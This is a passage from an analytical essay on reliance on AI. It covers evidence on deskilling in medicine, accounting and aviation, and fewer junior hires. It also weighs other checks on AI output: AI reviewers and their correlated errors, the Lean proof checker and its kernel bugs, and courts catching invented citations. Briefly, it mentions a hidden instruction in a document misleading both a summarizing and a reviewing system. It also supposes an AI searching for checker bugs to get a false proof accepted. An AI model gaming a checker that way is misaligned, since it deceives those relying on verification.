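Another of the study's results suggests that the patients had changed. On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had any AI. Yet a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited in the paper, found that AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that they did worse even with help, or the later patients simply had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues favour a loss of skill, and add that it may have made AI look better than it is in some of those trials by lowering the detection rates of doctors working without it.

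Two further details make the finding less alarming. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest. Some of that would happen by chance, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three. And the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination was almost unchanged.

Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected overreliance on AI, according to Fortune (2025). But Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, saw several reasons not to conclude that AI alone was responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). A review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

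### A Norwegian trial finds no loss

A later trial found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, each working first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. These polyps are easier to record than adenomas, which have to be confirmed by a laboratory test.

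The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. Their overall rise from 31.9% to 36.3% disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations. The three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did very few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. So AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but apparently did not change how well they did without it.

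The trial could have missed a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points but just excludes one of six, the size of the Polish fall. Pedersen and colleagues also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection rates without AI held steady after AI arrived. However, doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide some loss.

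The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors kept their skill but paid less attention on days without AI. The change in patients may well also explain most of the fall in the Polish study. For now, the case that AI deskills experienced doctors is weak, though even a temporary lapse could harm patients examined on days without AI.

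Suppose the Polish figure is right after all, and that people who check AI output lose as much skill. The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is about a fifth, so a reviewer who used to catch half of an AI system's errors would catch 40% of them. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, the share of its output with uncaught errors would rise from 5% to 6%. That is a real harm, but the system's error rate would only have to fall from 10% to 8.3% to offset it.

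### The accountants who did not know what they had lost

People can lose much more skill when they stop doing a task altogether. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish company of almost 1,000 employees that did accounting for other firms. Its work included tracking fixed assets such as machinery. A firm that buys a machine spreads the cost over several years, and in Finland the amount it records in its accounts can differ from the amount it reports for tax. If nobody reconciles the two, the differences accumulate and become very hard to trace.

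The company had software that did all this. The accountants typed in the details of each asset, and the software calculated the amounts and filled in the tax forms. The 2018 account says the company used it for over a decade, while the follow-up, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), says seven years. In 2015 the company switched to a more general accounting system, which left the accountants to do most of this work by hand. They found that they didn't know how to do it.

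Nobody had noticed the loss of skill because the software worked so well. "The software was so perfect," one accountant said, half joking. The tax office and the auditors did not complain about its reports, and when the tax office had a question about an unusual case, the software had often already printed the answer. The supplier updated the software whenever the law changed, so the accountants felt that training on new rules concerned the software more than it concerned them. They rarely opened the help feature that explained each procedure.

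The accountants even had trouble specifying what the new system should do, since they did not know everything the old one had been doing. The company left out what somebody had called a "luxury feature", which was in fact the function that allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax figures. Eventually the balance sheet stopped adding up, and the accountants discovered that nobody had made these entries for two years. The loss of the old system was planned, but this failure went unnoticed because the people who took over did not know that the task existed.

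The accounting firm's staff did recover by studying the regulations, copying the old software's forms into spreadsheets, comparing their results with its past output, writing manuals and taking courses. For the hardest cases, they paid the software's supplier for advice. The change frustrated the accounting manager, but she or he saw some good in staff having to understand the figures again. The recovery would presumably have been slower if the supplier had gone out of business or if every other accounting firm had lost the same software that month.

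The case includes both deskilling and never-skilling. One accountant forgot how to do the work by hand, and another had never done it before the software arrived. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue in the follow-up that people who rely on software pay less attention to what it does, do less to maintain their own knowledge and check its output less, which makes them rely on it more.

These findings all rely on what people at one company remembered, and only three of the first paper's interviewees had used both systems. Nobody tested the accountants before and after. But the missing entries are hard evidence. The case is also useful because companies seldom remove software that works, so they seldom learn which skills their staff have lost.

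### Skills that nobody needs

People have lost plenty of skills to machines without much harm. Few adults can do long division quickly now that they have calculators, and many drivers would struggle to cross an unfamiliar city without GPS. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that losing obsolete skills is part of the benefit of technology, since people can better spend the time on other things. The accounting manager also thought automation was the right choice, because doing the work by hand used up nearly all the profit.

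Losing a skill matters to this argument only if someone still needs it to check the machine or take over from it. Hardly anyone needs long division for either purpose, because calculators are almost never wrong and are easy to replace. Being able to estimate the size of an answer still helps people catch typing mistakes, but that is a different and easier skill. Losing the ability to navigate without GPS matters slightly more, because the signal can fail, but a lost driver can usually read the signs or ask someone.

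Today's chatbots are less reliable than calculators. A chatbot that gets 14% of voting questions wrong needs a user who can recognize the mistakes or knows where to check the answers. The comparison with calculators will become fairer as AI improves, and it is already fair for spelling and grammar. The accountants' loss of skill mattered because the company removed the software, and because accountants can be legally responsible for the tax reports they file even if they don't understand them.

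How much it matters to lose a skill depends on what the skill is for. Forgetting the exact wording of a command does a programmer little harm, since AI or a web search can supply it, but a programmer who can no longer work out why a program gives the wrong total has lost the means of checking the AI's work.

### What pilots kept and what they lost

Aviation has much longer experience than office work of automation taking over skilled tasks. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control had mostly held up, even though they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying by hand, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display,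 deciding which step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

This pattern is discouraging for people who use AI at a desk, because nearly all of their work is of the second kind. Recognising a failed instrument is also the closest thing in a cockpit to recognising a wrong answer from a chatbot. But the study was small and had no record of the same pilots' performance years earlier, so it can't distinguish skills they had lost from skills they had never been good at.

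The difference between losing a skill and never learning it matters in the best-known accident of this type, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. People often cite the crash as an example of pilots losing their skills to automation, but at least part of the problem was never-skilling, which more practice at what they already knew would not have fixed.

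Pilots are also an unusually favourable case, because they have to pass regular simulator tests, whereas most users of AI never have to show that they can do the work without it.

### Fewer beginners

Never-skilling can also happen because people don't get the jobs they would have learned in. Junior lawyers, accountants and programmers have traditionally learned their trade by doing routine work that was useful to the firm. If AI does that work more cheaply, a firm has less reason to hire them. It may still want experienced staff in ten years, but it can hope to hire people trained by another firm, and if every firm reasons this way, nobody trains them.

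American white-collar employment has been weak enough to make this a serious concern. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) on a November study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, so it probably fell heavily on people looking for their first job.

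The study names AI only as a possible cause, and the link is weak. White-collar employment began to fall in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies could have replaced anyone with it. Interest rates had risen steeply over the previous year, and many technology companies were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic. The 1.5 million figure also depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. AI may well explain more of the recent shortfall than of the early part, but we can't tell how much from the total.

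Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't is somewhat more informative, because high interest rates affect both. Fan cites two early studies, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger and by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, as evidence that junior hiring has fallen at firms that adopted AI. But the firms that adopted AI first may be the ones that had hired too many people earlier.

If junior hiring has fallen, whatever the reason, the number of experts will take years to fall too. Suppose a profession takes on 100 beginners a year, each becomes an expert after ten years, and each then works for another 25. It has 2,500 experts. If hiring falls by 30%, the number of experts stays the same for ten years and then falls by 30 a year, so after 20 years it is down by 12%. Even if the profession fully restores hiring at that point, the number keeps falling for another ten years while the new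 beginners train, until it is down by 24%.

These losses are gradual, and they may not matter if AI later needs fewer experts to check it. The beginners who are still hired might also learn faster with a good AI tutor. But an employer that cuts junior hiring in 2026 is guessing how many experts it will need in the late 2030s to catch the AI's mistakes, and will have little time to correct a bad guess.

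## Checks that do not depend on the user: other AI systems, proof checkers and courts

Users miss many AI errors, but an error does harm only if every later check misses it too. If the other company's lawyer had looked up the invented precedent before anyone signed, the office worker's carelessness would have done very little harm. The argument therefore depends on its fourth premise, that other checks do not catch the errors users miss. Three kinds of check do not depend on the user: a second AI system that reviews the first one's work, a program that verifies proofs, and a court where an opponent is looking for mistakes.

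### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer reads a document and lists suspected errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and had AI reviewers look for them. The reviewers were leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and two commercial tools. The best, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors for about 30 cents a paper. The worst, a commercial tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

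The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak had deleted from one paper the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of the plan they had registered in advance. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the one that gave the result they wanted, so a careful human reviewer would ask about this.

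The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for each planted error it found. Some of the other comments presumably pointed to real flaws already in the papers, but Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms. Somebody has to read about 51 comments per paper, and an author who finds most of them wrong may start to skip them.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did measure false alarms, by giving AI reviewers copies of papers with and without planted errors. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers and tested 12 reviewers. The best caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and most had false-positive rates below 10%. The choice of model mattered most. Given the same instructions, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors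 they caught, and two small models trained specially for reviewing caught less than 3%.

Tools helped when they gave the model something it lacked. Claude caught 79% of the numerical errors in astrophysics by reading alone, and 91% when it could also write and run code. In astrophysics, the hardest errors to catch were misreported sources. Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, reads the papers a document cites and caught 47% of these errors. No other system caught more than 27%. In machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better, several systems caught more than half of such errors without reading the cited papers.

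AI judges also have trouble spotting omissions in medical notes. Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of consultation notes, each with one good note and one flawed copy, and asked AI judges to score them against the transcript. When the flaw was something added or altered, the judges rated the flawed copy lower 79% to 94% of the time, depending on their design. When the flaw was a missing fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and random scoring would have achieved 50%. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote did not make the judges usable for this task.

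The AI judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, which gave it specific facts to check instead of a vague question about what was missing. Even so, the version that caught the most found only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it raised false alarms on 6% of the good ones. The doctors in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as other errors, so a doctor and an AI reviewer may each catch some errors that the other misses.

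An AI reviewer that misses 29% of errors is still very useful. In the earlier worked example, 10% of drafts were wrong and a calibrated worker checked each one for about 12 minutes. If an AI reviewer removes 71% of the errors first, only 2.9% of the drafts that reach the worker are wrong, and about 6 minutes of checking per draft gives the same final error rate. The real saving would be smaller, because false alarms take time and the remaining errors may be harder for a person to find.

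### Errors that AI systems share

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, we might expect both to miss 30% of 30%, or 9%. This is right only if one reviewer's misses tell us nothing about the other's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the reviewers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

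share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, the share that both miss is 9% + ρ × 21%, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0, both miss 9%, and at a correlation of 1 they miss the same errors, so the second reviewer adds nothing. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge whether claims were true, and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between their written answers. At that correlation, both reviewers miss about 14%, so adding the second reviewer cuts missed errors by about half, compared with 70% if their misses were uncorrelated.

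With more reviewers, the gap grows between how often they would all miss an error if their misses were independent and how often they actually do. If the 11 systems in Litvak's results had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, but they all missed seven out of 100 errors.

Models also tend to give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. A model that marks another's work by its own answers approves any mistake it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves.

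Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that better AI reviewers will be less independent of the systems they check. Part of the pattern may be harmless, because when the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. Some wrong options are also easy to mistake for the right one, as they were for people solving the puzzles in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

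Later studies found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by another kind of AI judge. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges was worth only about two independent votes.

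When Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing models from different families hardly changed the share of false claims that both accepted, although the usual advice is to choose a reviewer from a different company or model family. The share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. Mixing families lowered the correlation more clearly, from 0.36 to 0.26 by the first method. The formula shows why accuracy matters more. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of false claims with a correlation of 0.36 both miss about 10%, while two that each miss 30% with a correlation of 0.26 both miss over 14%.

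Combining AI systems works better for finding errors than for choosing answers. On the Colombian law questions, the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random between four options would do about as well, and the user still has to know which model to believe. Litvak's pooled reviewers avoided this problem because one system was enough to flag an error, and a person could then look at the passage. However, pooling produces a longer list with more false alarms.

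Correlation also makes it hard to tell how many errors remain. Suppose a document has 100 errors and two reviewers each find 70. If they work independently, about 49 errors will be on both lists, and an editor who doesn't know the total can estimate it as 70 × 70 ÷ 49 = 100. With a correlation of 0.25, the lists share about 54 errors, and the same method gives a total of about 90. The editor would think about 5 errors were left when there were about 14.

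We can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two, and separately whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, each must have made a mistake, because the two answers contradict each other. But if both models answer both questions wrongly, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error. Manipulation can also produce shared errors, since an instruction hidden in a document may reach both the system that summarizes the document and the one that reviews the summary.

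### Proof checkers

A proof checker is much more reliable than an AI reviewer, but it checks only whether every step of a mathematical proof follows from the rules of logic. Both the proof and the statement it proves must be written in a formal language. Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that people used to write such proofs by hand, and that the one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of work. In 2026 AI systems became able to write them quickly. AI wrote Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines, in 11 days.

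Reading one of those lines every second, eight hours a day, would take a person 451 days. Lean checks them all, whether the author was a careful mathematician or an AI system that often hallucinates, so for this kind of work the user does not need to check the proof.

Lean does not check that a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog on mathematics in Lean, gives a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement, though it would reject any proof of it. The opposite mistake, which makes a statement too easy to prove, is more dangerous because an AI system can then produce a valid proof of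 a statement the author did not intend.

An expert can usually check a statement in minutes if it relies on definitions from Lean's main library, which people have reviewed carefully. Other statements need thousands of lines of new definitions. For example, the company Axiom announced an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most complicated of these definitions carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

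On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, about 45% of them with code for the proof checker Lean. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, which ruined an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. A formal check prevents this sort of error, because Lean rejects a proof that depends on a wrong sign.

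Roughly 400 of the manuscripts had no such check. Xena counted 290 results with Lean code, but in around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, so Lean had not checked it. For example, OpenAI claims in one paper to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean checked more than it did.

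A checked theorem can also come with a faulty explanation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted this proof, but the written argument was still wrong.

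Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the written paper is stronger than the corresponding one that Lean checked. The researchers do not say that the written estimate is wrong, and the theorem still holds. The difference matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the estimate, but it hardly affects someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true.

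AI systems can get better at writing statements that the proof checker Lean accepts without getting equally better at getting the meaning right. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent use Lean's feedback while it translated mathematical statements into Lean. Many more of its translations then compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as properly written, but nearly half of the increase came from translations that failed a test of whether they kept the original meaning. The test used two AI judges and rejected some good translations, so the true share is probably lower.

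Lean can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step. The developers fixed the bug an hour after receiving a report of it, according to their account in skybrian's post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Testing with AI then found three more bugs of this kind, which the developers fixed in September, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

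An accidental error is very unlikely to fit one of these bugs, but an AI system that searches for any way to make Lean accept its proof might find one. A second checker helps. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that nanoda, a separate program that checks Lean proofs, did not have the July bug. But nanoda had a different bug at the time, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both bugs. Two checkers with unrelated flaws therefore protect very well against accidental errors, but somewhat less well against someone who is trying to fool them.

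### Invented cases in court

Courts have been catching AI errors since at least 2023, when two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* sanctioned them, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI invented. More than 800 involve licensed lawyers, and most of the others involve people representing themselves.

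The count comes from a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that such cases appeared two or three times a month when Charlotin began, and about five times a day by May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 cases in late November.

In June 2025 the High Court in London considered two English cases together, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on the client's research without checking it. The court referred lawyers from both cases to their regulators and warned that citing false material could amount to contempt of court. Lee (2026) knew of only two or three British cases in February 2025, but by October 2026 had collected 100 entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination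 Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. The newest 13, including *DPP v Micura* and *A v R (Recognition of Divorce)*, come from courts ranging from employment tribunals to the High Court. Lee attributes 64% of the entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, and warns that some are only suspected uses of AI.

Sanctions for false AI citations vary widely. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in November 2026 a Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two attorneys after the court itself found invented authorities in their brief. A New York federal judge ended a case as a punishment. The judge then ordered the attorney responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had found the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

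Invented cases are easy to catch because a citation gives an exact place to look. CourtListener, a free legal database, can compare a brief's citations with more than 18 million in its records. The check takes seconds and needs almost no legal skill. The reader can then look into any citation without a match, which may still be real because no database is complete.

Opponents also have a good reason to look for mistakes. An office worker who checks a draft may bear only a tenth of the loss from a missed error, but a lawyer who finds a fake case in the other side's brief helps a client and may be paid for the work. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal in which the plaintiff's lawyers found six invented cases in the defendant's opening brief. The defendant's side called them citation or formatting errors, then cited more fake cases, and its papers eventually contained 23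 fake citations.

A journal could look up its references about as easily as a court can, but authors, reviewers and editors mostly do not gain by finding a fake one. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* describes an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers in which the rate of invented references had risen more than twelvefold since 2023. The researchers are now asking journals to run automatic checks before they publish.

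### Real cases that do not support the point

A lawyer can also cite a real case for a point it does not support. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes five kinds of citation error. A database lookup can catch two of them, citations to cases that do not exist and citations that lead to a different case from the one named. Catching the other three (wrong page references, inaccurate quotations and misdescribed cases) requires the text of the court's opinion.

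A computer that has the text of a court opinion can easily check a quotation from it word for word. Checking whether the case supports the lawyer's point is harder, because somebody has to read the opinion and understand both its argument and the lawyer's. That takes perhaps half an hour of skilled reading, compared with a few seconds for a lookup. The opposing lawyer still has a motive to do it, but a brief may cite 40 cases, and the client may not want to pay for 20 hours of work. A person without a lawyer may not be able to do it at all.

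Other errors do not affect the citations. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped a good argument from earlier filings or conceded a point unnecessarily. Opposing lawyers look hard for errors that help your case, but they will not point out mistakes like these, which weaken it.

Hallucinations in court filings seem to be getting rarer, or at least the ones people catch do. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. That explanation is probably right for invented cases, since a model that searches a legal database is less likely to make one up. Some of the decline may disappear, though, because Charlotin apparently adds some cases to the database late. Its total grew by 875 between late May and late November,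 about 200 more than the quarterly figures account for.

The errors may also be changing. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that they are now often false quotations or false statements about the law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). If misdescribed cases are replacing invented ones, the count could fall while the number of misleading briefs stays the same.

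The database includes only errors that somebody caught and a court mentioned in a decision. It leaves out fake cases in disputes that settled before anyone checked the citations, and misdescribed cases that persuaded the judge. So 2,334 is a minimum for the errors that reached courts, and we can't tell from it what share the courts catch. The database may also include a few errors that people made without AI. In Canada, courts flagged 249 fictitious citations in 138 decisions between January 2024 and April 2026, but found or presumed that AI was responsible in only 102 of those decisions, according to National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis*.

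Charlotin does not think there are many cases, which seems fair given that courts handle many millions of disputes a year. To find out how many errors go uncaught, somebody would have to read every authority cited in a random sample of briefs. That would be expensive, but we would learn more from it than from another thousand entries in the database.

### Which work has a cheap check

Checks are easiest when the result can be compared with something definite. A programmer can run tests, a bookkeeper can compare totals with the bank's, and a court can look up a cited case. Formal mathematics is the best example, but few other fields can define a correct result so precisely. A hospital can't write down "the right treatment for this patient" in a form that a proof checker such as Lean could check.

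This helps in programming, where reliance on AI has gone furthest. Tests catch many errors without anyone reading the code, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers took over much of the reading without a visible rise in reversed changes. But a security hole that no test checks for can remain for years, and code can pass every test while becoming steadily harder for people to maintain.

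Summaries, clinical notes and research papers are harder to check. An AI reviewer can catch a good share of false statements by comparing them with their sources, but it is poor at noticing omissions. Misdescribed sources are also hard to catch unless the reviewer reads them. For these documents, a second AI system is worth adding to a human check but cannot yet replace it.

Personal advice has the weakest protection against mistakes. A voter who asks a chatbot for a registration deadline has no opponent looking for errors and no colleague reviewing the answer, and may discover a mistake only at the polling place. Someone who asks about a rash or a clause in a lease is in a similar position. Users can often check an answer easily, for example by looking up the deadline on an official website, but nobody else will do it for them.

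So the fourth premise is false for much of programming and mathematics, partly true for documents that other people review, and mostly true for private advice. Where the checks work, they also reduce the number of people who need the relevant skill. A thousand mathematicians can rely on a Lean proof if a few experts have read its statement carefully. Those experts still have to be good at reading such statements, because a mistake they miss will mislead everyone who trusts the check.

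## How many users can lose AI at once, and what they fall back on

The argument's last premise is that failures affect many users at once and leave them with little to fall back on. A firm that loses its AI system while its competitors keep theirs can switch suppliers or pay another firm to do the work. If everyone loses AI at the same time, neither option helps much. A second supplier is therefore less useful the more often it fails at the same time as the first.

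### When two services fail together

Reliability engineers estimate this with the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in 1975 for safety systems in nuclear plants. Suppose two services are each down for a share u of the time, and a share β of that downtime comes from causes that stop both. Then

share of time both are down = βu + ((1 − β)u)²

The βu term covers shared failures, and the squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide.

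If each service is down 0.5% of the time, someone who uses only one loses about 44 hours a year. With two services that fail independently (β = 0), both are down for about 13 minutes a year. If they share 10% of their failures (β = 10%), both are down for about 4.6 hours. Nearly all of that time comes from the shared failures, so adding a third service that shares them too would save only about 11 minutes a year. Cutting β to 5% would save more than two hours.

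The numbers are illustrative, though 0.5% is about right for chatbots. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the companies' own uptime figures for the 90 days to early September 2026, which were 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website. That is about 8 hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude. The 10% is a guess, because outsiders can't see which suppliers the AI companies share.

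AI services share quite a few of the systems they depend on. Tauschek, in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, writes that companies with separate data centres may still rely on the same cloud provider, network or login service. In June 2025 a faulty update at Google Cloud also disrupted several services at Cloudflare, a separate company that stored data there. A customer who had bought from both companies for safety would have had trouble with both. In October 2025 a fault in one region of Amazon's cloud disrupted ChatGPT, Slack and Snapchat. Even direct competitors share equipment. According to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX, whose AI business makes the rival chatbot Grok.

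### The outages of September 3, 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of Thursday, September 3, 2026. Individual outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that it was unusual for all three to go down at once. The times below are US Eastern.

| Service | Start | End | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9:26 a.m. | 12:16 p.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
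| Grok | 9:30 a.m. | Shortly after 1 p.m. | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 10:43 a.m. | 12:55 p.m. | A routing error |

The times come from Tauschek and the causes from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI applied a fix after 34 minutes, but error rates rose again. All three companies had open incidents from 10:43 to 12:16, about an hour and a half, although some requests still got through. Google's Gemini may have had problems too. Users and outside monitoring services reported failures between about 10:45 and 11:15, but Google never confirmed an incident.

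Nobody has confirmed a common cause. Some coverage blamed a Microsoft cloud region, but Notebookcheck found no sign of the fault in Microsoft's public records. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found that the available status information did not establish a shared cloud or network failure.

A link between the Claude and Grok outages is plausible. The two systems failed within minutes of each other, and Bell (2026), in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, reported that SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, apologized to its "compute partners" for the outage in Memphis. Colossus 1 is also in Memphis. But Anthropic did not say whose infrastructure had failed, so the link remains a guess.

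ChatGPT failed more than an hour later, and a routing error sounds like a separate problem. Tauschek suggests that users and software switching away from a failed service may have added load to the others. This seems unlikely to explain much of ChatGPT's failure, since ChatGPT has far more users than Claude or Grok and could probably absorb some of theirs without difficulty.

Coincidence is also possible. Outages cluster in working hours, when engineers change software and traffic peaks, so even independent outages overlap more than they would if spread evenly over time. If they were independent and evenly spread, the published uptime figures imply that OpenAI and Anthropic would both be down for only about three minutes in 90 days. OpenAI logged 36 incidents in July and 19 in August, most of them presumably minor, so some were bound to overlap with another company's. A single morning of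 simultaneous outages is therefore weak evidence about β.

### Overloaded backups

A backup also needs enough capacity for everyone who switches to it. Suppose three AI companies of equal size each run at 70% of capacity. If one fails and its users divide evenly between the other two, each of those would need 105% of its capacity. Both may then slow down or fail, even if they share no supplier with the first company. To absorb the failure, each company would normally have to run at no more than two-thirds of capacity.

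Automatic systems can make this worse by repeatedly resending failed requests. Tauschek notes that agents are a particular problem because one failed request may interrupt several minutes of work and leave changes half made. An agent that has paid a bill but not yet recorded the payment might pay it again when it restarts.

### What stopped and what continued

The best evidence on what people do without AI comes from records of their activity during outages. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that stock trading fell significantly while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies that had just released news. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He measured trading by ordinary investors in five-minute intervals and found that volume fell by 5.6% during ChatGPT outages. This shows that some investors rely on ChatGPT, though more than 94%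 of the usual trading volume went ahead during the outages.

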